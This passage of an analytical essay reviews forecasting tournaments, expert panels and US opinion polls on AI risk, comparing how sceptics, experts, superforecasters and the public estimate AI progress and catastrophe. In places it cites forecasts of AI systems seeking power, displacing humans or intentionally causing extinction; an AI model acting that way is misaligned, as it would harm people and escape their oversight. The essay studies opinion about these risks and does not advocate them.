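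Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. At the end, participants listed the best three arguments for each side, and their summaries of their opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents wrote. Concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics doubted an AI could kill everyone, and sceptics knew that their opponents relied on instrumental convergence. But people can summarise an argument without understanding why anyone finds it convincing. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on each side thought the other was misunderstanding them. A harder test would be whether outsiders could tell which side had written each summary.

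The crux scores show that different short-term expectations explain a little of the disagreement, but different long-term expectations seem to explain more. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy powerful systems widely. Greenblatt pointed out that the question about displacement was ambiguous, since it could cover a world in which people willingly defer to AI advisers that serve them well.

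The last explanation is a difference in outlook that goes beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something much smarter.

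One participant, Teshi, described the two habits of reasoning as "default-success" and "default-failure". If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of one half, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with the same probability, the probability of extinction is about 97%. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of every step and still reach very different estimates, because they disagree about what happens by default.

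The groups also trusted different people. Sceptics would learn most from finding that superforecasters had become more worried, and concerned participants from finding that prominent alignment researchers had become less worried. The median sceptic's estimate would not change if those researchers became less worried. For the median pair, learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would widen the disagreement by about 10% in expectation.

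This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is less solid than the forecasts, because it comes from participants' comments and Rosenberg and colleagues didn't measure outlook separately. They could have tested the explanation by asking the same people to argue about something other than AI. If sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments on that topic, the case for a general difference in outlook would be much stronger.

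### Near-agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. These were extinction caused by AI, a fall of at least half in the human population, or a drop in average human well-being below 4 out of 10, whether through misuse, misalignment or (for well-being) accidents. The medians were:

| When at least one of these happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
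|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

In the last row, which Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise, the sceptics give a 30% chance of severe harm and the concerned give 40%. (The sceptics' column adds up to 110% because each figure is a separate median.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents this result as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe.

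The groups came closer when the question covered milder outcomes and a longer period, but which change mattered more depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics' median. For the wider set of outcomes, it was under five times as high by 2100 and 1.3 times as high within a thousand years. Measured as a ratio, most of the convergence came from including milder outcomes. In percentage points, including them widened the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the period narrowed it to 10.

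So the agreement is about severe harm in general and may not extend to extinction. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters likewise both thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

I'd be wary of leaning on the thousand-year figures themselves.

Most evidence on forecasters' accuracy comes from questions about the next two years, and many participants stressed how speculative their long-run estimates were. Two groups with little idea what the year 3000 will look like could both give estimates of 30% or 40% without sharing any view of how AI will develop.

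### Opposed beliefs or different timing?

Many of the sceptics didn't think AI was safe. One wrote "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Their forecasts suggest that the sceptics and the concerned disagreed more about timing and burden of proof than about whether AI is dangerous.

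But timing can't fully explain the disagreement. Both groups expected powerful AI this century, so the 405 years between their dates for AI displacing humans mostly reflect different views of what happens after it arrives. That depends on whether AI systems would seek power and whether they could take it, so the groups disagree about AI itself.

The groups also differed over which dangers were most likely by 2100:

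| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 0.01% | 3% |
| Humans use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Human misuse of AI causes a large drop in well-being | 4% | 2% |

The concerned group's estimates were 600 times the sceptics' for intentional extinction by AI, but only 17 times for extinction through misuse. For misuse that makes life much worse without killing everyone, the sceptics gave the higher estimate. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so concerned participants had less probability left for milder harms, but setting aside about 16% for extinction would only reduce a 4% estimate to about 3.4%. The reversal is hard to explain if the groups differ only in how worried they are about AI. With 11 people in each group, the result doesn't prove that one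 group fears misuse and the other fears misalignment, but it is a reason to put the question to a larger sample.

The two groups' forecasts of economic growth did not overlap. Sceptics gave a probability of between 0.1% and 11.2% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, while concerned participants gave between 15% and 75%. The institute hadn't chosen anyone for their views on growth, so beliefs about growth and risk clearly go together in this sample. But participants disagreed, even within their own group, about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would see more risk if it happened, eight less and four no difference. According to the institute's forum summary, members of each group also disagreed about which AI dangers were most likely, which makes it harder to treat either group as sharing a single set of beliefs.

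Recruiting from the two ends of a continuum would produce much of this separation, so the results can't show whether the middle is empty.

Even so, the two groups' estimates almost overlapped by the end of the project. The most worried sceptic put the risk at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%. Someone who gave 5%, the median answer among the machine learning authors in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, would have fallen between the recruitment thresholds for the two groups.

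## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute chose participants for the adversarial collaboration because they disagreed about AI risk. For its next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), it chose people for their profession or forecasting record, regardless of their views on that risk. The panel is therefore better suited to finding people with views in the middle. But most of its questions are about how fast AI will advance and spread, and only a few are about catastrophe.

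### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute wanted experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, technical staff at leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public answered the same questions.

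The surveys began in June 2025, and the institute plans to run one roughly every month for at least three years. Each has five or six questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Experts earn $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90. For many quantities, respondents give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates, so the institute can measure how unsure each person is as well as how much people differ.

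The institute drew on pools of about 4,000 experts, and 280 of them (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. The share was 11% for policy specialists but only 3.5% for industry experts. The rest of the 339 seem to have joined by other routes, such as recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism, defined broadly to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to correct for the imbalance, the overall forecasts barely changed. But they checked this only for the first three surveys, which covered general progress, science and adoption. Estimates of catastrophe could depend much more on how many AI safety researchers took part.

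### How close the groups are on AI progress

The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked about the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The table combines its medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), with three forecasts from 2025:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
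|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI reaches 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | no figure |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
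| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | no figure | 10% |

The close agreement about 2026 is less impressive because respondents were forecasting only eight months ahead from a baseline of 1.5 hours, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

The groups disagreed about when AI would reach eight hours. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would do so in autumn 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030 and the median member of the public predicted 2037. Most respondents outside the superforecaster group therefore seem to have expected the trend to slow, or doubted it would last.

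The panel's AGI dates depend on a demanding definition and on the question format. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panellists would agree that such a system exists. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and the experts' median date, if it does happen, is 2050. Together, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Machine learning researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave even odds that AI would meet a standard that also includes physical tasks by 2042.

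Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Experts and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of them, while experts and the public were indistinguishable on only 9%. This contrast comes largely from sample size, because a comparison with 1,400 members of the public can detect smaller differences than one with 60 superforecasters. The gaps between the groups' forecasts are more alike. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time, and faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time.

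Groups can also agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five of them, but the median expert had still expected that score to take about five years.

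The same survey found that panellists can make similar forecasts for opposite reasons. Some thought AI companies were highly valued and building data centres quickly because of a bubble. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues dramatically without the companies needing more staff.

### Do the professions disagree?

The panel showed few statistically significant differences between professions. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on all 68 forecasts, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. These results offer little support for the stereotypes that economists doubt AI will progress quickly and that AI company employees expect it to.

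Modest differences between computer scientists and economists could still exist. On driverless cars, experts' forecasts for 2030 were clearly higher than the public's, with medians of 20% and 12%. Comparing 76 computer scientists with 68 economists would detect a difference that large only about three times in four. Later surveys would be even less likely to detect it, because the number of experts taking part fell by 23% after the first survey.

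Individual experts, however, disagree widely:

| Experts' forecasts in 2025 | A quarter said at most | Median | A quarter said at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 9% | 18% | 30% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
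| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

The professions differ so little that the spread within a typical one must be nearly this wide. Even if two professions averaged half a standard deviation above the other two, profession would account for only about 6% of the variation in forecasts. Knowing that someone is an economist is therefore little help in predicting how fast they expect AI to progress.

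Some of the spread comes from how people interpreted the questions. On the mathematics question, people who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while those who gave low probabilities applied a stricter standard.

Experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and 49% from individual experts' uncertainty. For assisted work hours in 2030, the combined standard deviation was 22 percentage points, which corresponds to about 15 points of disagreement between experts and 16 points of uncertainty for a typical expert.

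That much uncertainty could hide camps in the combined forecasts that Murphy and colleagues plot. Suppose the experts formed two equal camps, and everyone in a camp gave the same forecast. If disagreement between the camps made up 51% of the variation, their central forecasts would differ by about two standard deviations of an individual expert's uncertainty. Two bell curves that close together merge into a single broad hump. A plot of each expert's central forecast would show a gap much more clearly.

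### Are there consistent fast and slow forecasters?

If there are fast-progress and slow-progress camps, someone who expects many driverless cars should also expect many AI-discovered drugs and an early date for AGI. Murphy and colleagues plan to check this by searching for "schools of thought", which they define as clusters of similar responses to a set of questions. The panel is unusually well suited to this because hundreds of people have answered dozens of the same questions. No results seem to have been published yet.

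The written explanations suggest two general outlooks. On many questions, people with high forecasts extend recent trends, while people with low forecasts emphasise bottlenecks, regulation or the limits of current AI designs. But the institute summarises each question separately, so the summaries don't show whether the same people give high forecasts each time.

The group medians don't fit a single scale from slow to fast very well. Superforecasters expected less than half as many driverless trips as experts did, but nearly twice the share of drug sales. The public expected more than experts from AI-discovered drugs in 2027 and less in 2040. Superforecasters were also the most bullish group on AI overtaking the best human forecasters, according to the institute's summary of its fifth survey. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full report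 tells a very different story. (Good Judgment is the company through which the institute recruited its superforecasters.)

A forecast can also depend on details that have little to do with the general pace of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a different survey, in which forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark but overestimated it on a coding benchmark. The median forecast for the coding benchmark was 88%, and the result was 81%. Many forecasters had expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores, and some thought the companies were training their models specifically for the coding benchmark.

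The best published evidence on individuals comes from a question the institute asked twice, nine months apart. Panellists estimated how much AI will have affected society by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that asking the same panel a question repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise.

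Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The 74% figure is limited evidence of consistency, because one level either way covers much of the range that people normally use. If people's average levels have a standard deviation of 0.8, which is a plausible guess, about 62% would stay within one level even if their second answers were unrelated to their first.

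Among people who answered twice, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups halved without any organised debate. The public's average hardly changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

Panellists have also predicted how the panel will divide. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of panellists would eventually say that each description fitted best. Experts expected 23% to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow, which leaves about half for moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute originally presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its paper and the panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected. An expected share differs from a probability because someone could be certain that 23% of panellists will choose rapid, and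 therefore certain that most won't.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
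|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

The institute's post on the survey gives no matching figures for superforecasters or the public, so readers can't tell from it whether the groups agree about catastrophe. It compares them on a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave this a 62% chance, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Respondents most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and mentioned deliberate weaponisation less often.

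The survey also covered the risk of power concentration. The median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected about as many authoritarian states among the ten largest economies as there are now.

Superforecasters gave the highest probability of the smaller disaster, but they were also the most optimistic about AI overall. In the eighth survey, 70% of them expected AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. The public was the least optimistic group but gave the disaster the lowest probability, so it is hard to rank the three groups on a single scale of worry.

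### Why agreement about pace doesn't settle risk

Two groups can agree about how fast AI will progress and still disagree about its risk, because a risk estimate also depends on how dangerous AI would be at each pace. Suppose both groups give rapid progress a 25% chance. One puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't, so its overall estimate is 4%. The other puts those risks at 1% and 0.2%, so its overall estimate is 0.4%.

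The experts' answers suggest that the pace of AI progress isn't the main source of the largest disagreements. The median expert's estimate for 2100 would rise only fivefold if they went from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed eightfold on extinction from AI, and the two sides of the adversarial collaboration ended about 170-fold apart on existential catastrophe. Those questions covered worse outcomes than the panel's did, and such outcomes might depend more on pace, though both sides of the collaboration already expected powerful AI this century.

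The tournament's AI experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, above the panel's median even for rapid progress. This difference is not good evidence that experts have become less worried since the tournament. The tournament's experts were a small group of AI specialists, whereas the panel includes economists and policy researchers, and the institute chose its panellists for their prominence. Tournament participants also estimated the risk without assuming any particular pace of progress, and they debated their answers, whereas panellists answer alone. The institute would need to ask the tournament's specialists again to find out whether expert opinion has changed.

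## Four classes of concern in the US public

Nobody seems to have tested yet whether LEAP's panellists fall into schools of thought, but Rafe and colleagues have run a similar test on the US public. They applied latent class analysis to 5,255 adults' answers to an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, and sorted the respondents into four classes by their views of AI. They conclude that Americans form qualitatively distinct groups rather than varying along a single continuum, but most of their results fit a continuum at least as well.

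Six of the nine questions asked how concerned people were, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely", about:

- bias in AI's decisions;
- impersonation using AI;
- misuse of personal information;
- inaccurate information from AI;
- weaker connections between people;
- job losses.

The other three questions, each with three possible answers, asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they would trust it with important decisions, and whether AI regulation goes too far or not far enough.

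No question covered extinction, loss of control or the concentration of power. Impersonation and the misuse of personal information are kinds of misuse, but they are far less severe than an engineered pandemic. The classes therefore can't show whether the public divides over the three risks that commentators use to define camps.

| Class | Share | Answers on the six concerns | Distrust AI with important decisions | Want more regulation |
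|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Scattered, with 46–63% "not at all" or "not too" concerned | no figure | no figure |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Mostly "somewhat" concerned (54–76%) | 46% | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Mostly "very" concerned (48–59%) | 68% | 65% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Mostly "extremely" concerned (74–94%) | 79% | 67% |

"AI Ambivalent" is a confusing name for the least worried class, 44% of whom were more excited than concerned about AI. Bao had used "ambivalent" for people who expected AI to do both a lot of harm and a lot of good.

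Rafe and colleagues then looked at who belonged to each class, using the Concerned Pragmatists as the baseline. Men's odds of being AI Ambivalent were about twice women's. Compared with people aged 30 to 49, people aged 65 and over had half the odds of being AI Ambivalent and 30% lower odds of Extreme Alarm. Compared with white respondents, Black respondents had 40% higher odds of Extreme Alarm, and Hispanic respondents had 64% higher odds of being AI Ambivalent. Political independents had twice Democrats' odds of being Moderate Skeptics. Together, all these characteristics predicted people's class poorly (the pseudo-R² was 0.025, where 0 means no predictive value).

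### Types or degrees of concern?

Three of the classes correspond to adjacent answers (somewhat, very and extremely concerned), and the fourth contains people who are less concerned. No class is more worried than another about jobs but less worried about bias, and distrust of AI rises in the same order as concern. Dividing a single continuum of concern into four parts would produce the same ranking.

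The six concerns are also all related to one another. Rafe and colleagues measured the association between each pair with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and every pair scored between .327 and .447. Job losses and inaccurate information scored .335, close to several other pairs. That score should be much lower than the rest if some people worried mainly about their jobs and others mainly about inaccurate information.

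The statistics don't single out four classes either. BIC kept improving up to seven classes, the most that Rafe and colleagues tried. They chose four because the improvement tailed off after that, because one class in the five-class model would have held only 1.5% of the sample, and because the four classes were easy to interpret. But the improvement tailed off more sharply after three classes. The fourth class improved BIC by 69% less than the third did, while the fifth improved it by 39% less than the fourth did, so this criterion favours three classes over four. Leaving out a single question could also change the size of a class by as much as 8.5 percentage points. Rafe and colleagues consider that acceptable, though their smallest class holds only 10.6% of people.

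A further problem is that people within a class still differ. Answers to 26 of the 36 pairs of questions stayed related within classes, which violates the model's assumption of local independence. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to questions that share an answer scale, and describe two blocks of violations, one among the six concerns and one among the other three questions. Those blocks contain only 18 pairs, so at least eight violations must link a concern to one of the other questions, which a shared answer scale can't explain. Differences of degree between people in the same class would produce violations both within and between the blocks.

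### AI and dangerous driving

The Pew survey also asked about road safety, and people who worried more about AI tended to worry more about other drivers. The Extreme Alarm class rated all six driving hazards as more serious than any other class did, with the Concerned Pragmatists second. On phone use at the wheel, the four classes averaged 1.19, 1.20, 1.39 and 1.45 from most to least concerned about AI, on a three-point scale where lower means a bigger problem. The order of the two least worried classes varied by hazard. They tied on drunk driving, and the AI Ambivalent worried more about aggressive driving.

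Rafe and colleagues interpret this through the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in 1982. On this theory, people judge dangers according to their worldview, so their judgments of quite different dangers should be connected. Their interpretation could be right, but the survey didn't measure worldviews, and political ideology, the predictor closest to a worldview, barely helped to predict class. Douglas and Wildavsky were also trying to explain why people fear some dangers and disregard others, whereas in the Pew data broadly the same people worry more about everything.

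A simpler explanation is that some people are more anxious in general. The same may be true of forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, since those who gave higher estimates of AI risk also gave higher estimates of nuclear and biological risk.

Alternatively, some people may just prefer stronger answers. Someone who tends to choose "extremely" would land in Extreme Alarm, and someone who prefers the middle of a scale would land among the Moderate Skeptics. This might be why independents are so common there, if people who avoid picking a party also avoid picking strong answers. All six concern questions run in the same direction, so this habit would look the same as worry. It can't fully explain the classes, though, because 73% of the Extreme Alarm class chose "more concerned than excited", compared with 54% of the Concerned Pragmatists, and that isn't a stronger answer than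 "more excited than concerned".

One result doesn't fit a single scale of worry. The Moderate Skeptics were the most favourable to humans when asked whether AI or humans drive better, while the Extreme Alarm class was closer to the AI Ambivalent. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to Moderate Skeptics having the second-highest distrust of AI, but their own figures show more distrust in both of the more worried classes. They also suggest that the most alarmed people are pessimistic about the roads in general, which seems more promising, because people who think humans drive terribly could rate AI as better without thinking it drives well.

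### Do warnings of extinction displace other worries?

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi help fill the gap left by Pew's questions because they covered existential risks as well as immediate ones. In three studies between February and June 2024, three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines, and a control group read none. The headlines were about AI as an existential threat for one group, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation for another, and benefits for the third. In the first study, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter, and in the third they gave all three ratings.

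The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Critics of such headlines fear that they distract people from harms already under way, but the evidence for that is thin:

| Rating of immediate harms after existential headlines | First result | Third study, with 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
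| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed significance (*p* = .051), and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The simple average of the two results for impact is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten, so a slight distraction effect is still possible.

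*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites these experiments and argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. The experiments support this argument better than they support the post's title, because existential headlines clearly raised concern about immediate harms in only one study. The experiments also measured immediate reactions to a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that talk of extinction could still draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms, even if it doesn't change what individuals worry about.

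A result that Hoes and Gilardi mention only in passing may be the most useful one on whether people divide into camps. In their factor analysis, which finds questions whose answers move together, existential and immediate risks came out as separate factors. So the single scale that seems to run through Pew's six concerns may not extend to extinction, and a survey covering both might need two scales, though that wouldn't mean people fall into two camps.

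### Loss of control in recent polls

Polls from 2025 and 2026 have asked about the dangers missing from Pew's list, and worry about losing control of AI is now a majority view. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, in which 67% expected AI to have consequences beyond our control and 71% worried that it would put many people out of work for good, so at least 38% held both views. In another poll, reported in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 63% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control. In the same poll, 60% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to help with problems such as curing cancer, so at least 23% held both views.

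The worry seems, if anything, stronger in the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were nevertheless much more worried about people using AI to harm others. That puts misuse ahead of misalignment, as in the surveys of AI researchers, but it doesn't suggest that different people hold the two worries. Only 27% of the public aren't concerned about human survival, so if more than 54% fear misuse, which seems safe to assume, most of those who fear misuse must also be concerned about survival.

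The *Los Angeles Times* article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a similar overlap in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, so at least about six in ten must have said both were that important.

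### Party lines

If Americans had formed camps over AI, one might expect them to follow political parties, as they do on climate change. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, compared the two subjects directly. They asked national samples to rate scientists on 13 points, such as whether they are trustworthy and whether their work has unintended consequences, and calculated how much of the variation political ideology explained:

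| Scientists rated | Date | Variance explained by ideology | Gap between liberals and conservatives (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | November 2023 | 31% | 1.32 |
| Scientists in general | February 2025 | 17% | 0.85 |
| AI scientists | February 2024 | 7% | 0.48 |
| AI scientists | February 2025 | 2% | 0.28 |

Liberals had the more positive view in every case. Ideology mattered much less for AI than for the other subjects, and less in 2025 than in 2024. But opinions of AI scientists aren't the same as opinions of AI's dangers, since someone could trust the scientists and still fear what companies will do with their work.

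Surveys about the dangers themselves also found little partisan division up to 2025. The clearest case is the University of Wisconsin survey of October 2025, in which Democrats, Republicans and independents were within three percentage points of one another in calling AI very or extremely risky for society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). Age made more difference, as 57% of people aged 18 to 25 gave that answer, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. In the Pew data, Republicans had 20% higher odds of Extreme Alarm than Democrats did, but each step towards conservatism on a five-step scale lowered the odds by 10%. A Republican two steps more conservative than a Democrat would therefore have almost the same odds (0.90² × 1.20 = 0.97).

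Two further polls extend the comparison in both directions. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers one that the firm Public First ran for Politico in September 2026:

| Date | Answer | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or voters for their candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Worried about AI's risk to humanity | 70% | 60% |
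| October 2025 | AI very or extremely risky for society | 47% | 49% |
| September 2026 | AI almost certain to destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that it will | 61% | 72% |
| September 2026 | AI development should pause | 44% | 58% |
| October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about half | about three quarters |

The survey questions differ too much to measure a trend exactly, but Trump voters were more worried in 2023, and Democrats were more worried by 2026. The two sides differ most over how fast AI should be developed, and less over whether it is dangerous. Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and some of his supporters may be following his lead on policy while still worrying about the technology. In the Associated Press poll, most people in both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

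People who fear extinction also don't always support a pause. In the Politico poll, 63% of all respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw the risk and didn't choose a pause. Some of them may have wanted something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, a view respondents would not be able to express if they had to choose between pausing and carrying on.

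Even on whether AI is developing too fast, where the parties differ by 25 points, most of the disagreement is within the parties. About half of Republicans and three quarters of Democrats think it is. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a gap of this size would correspond to a correlation of about .26 between party and opinion, which is 7% of the variance.
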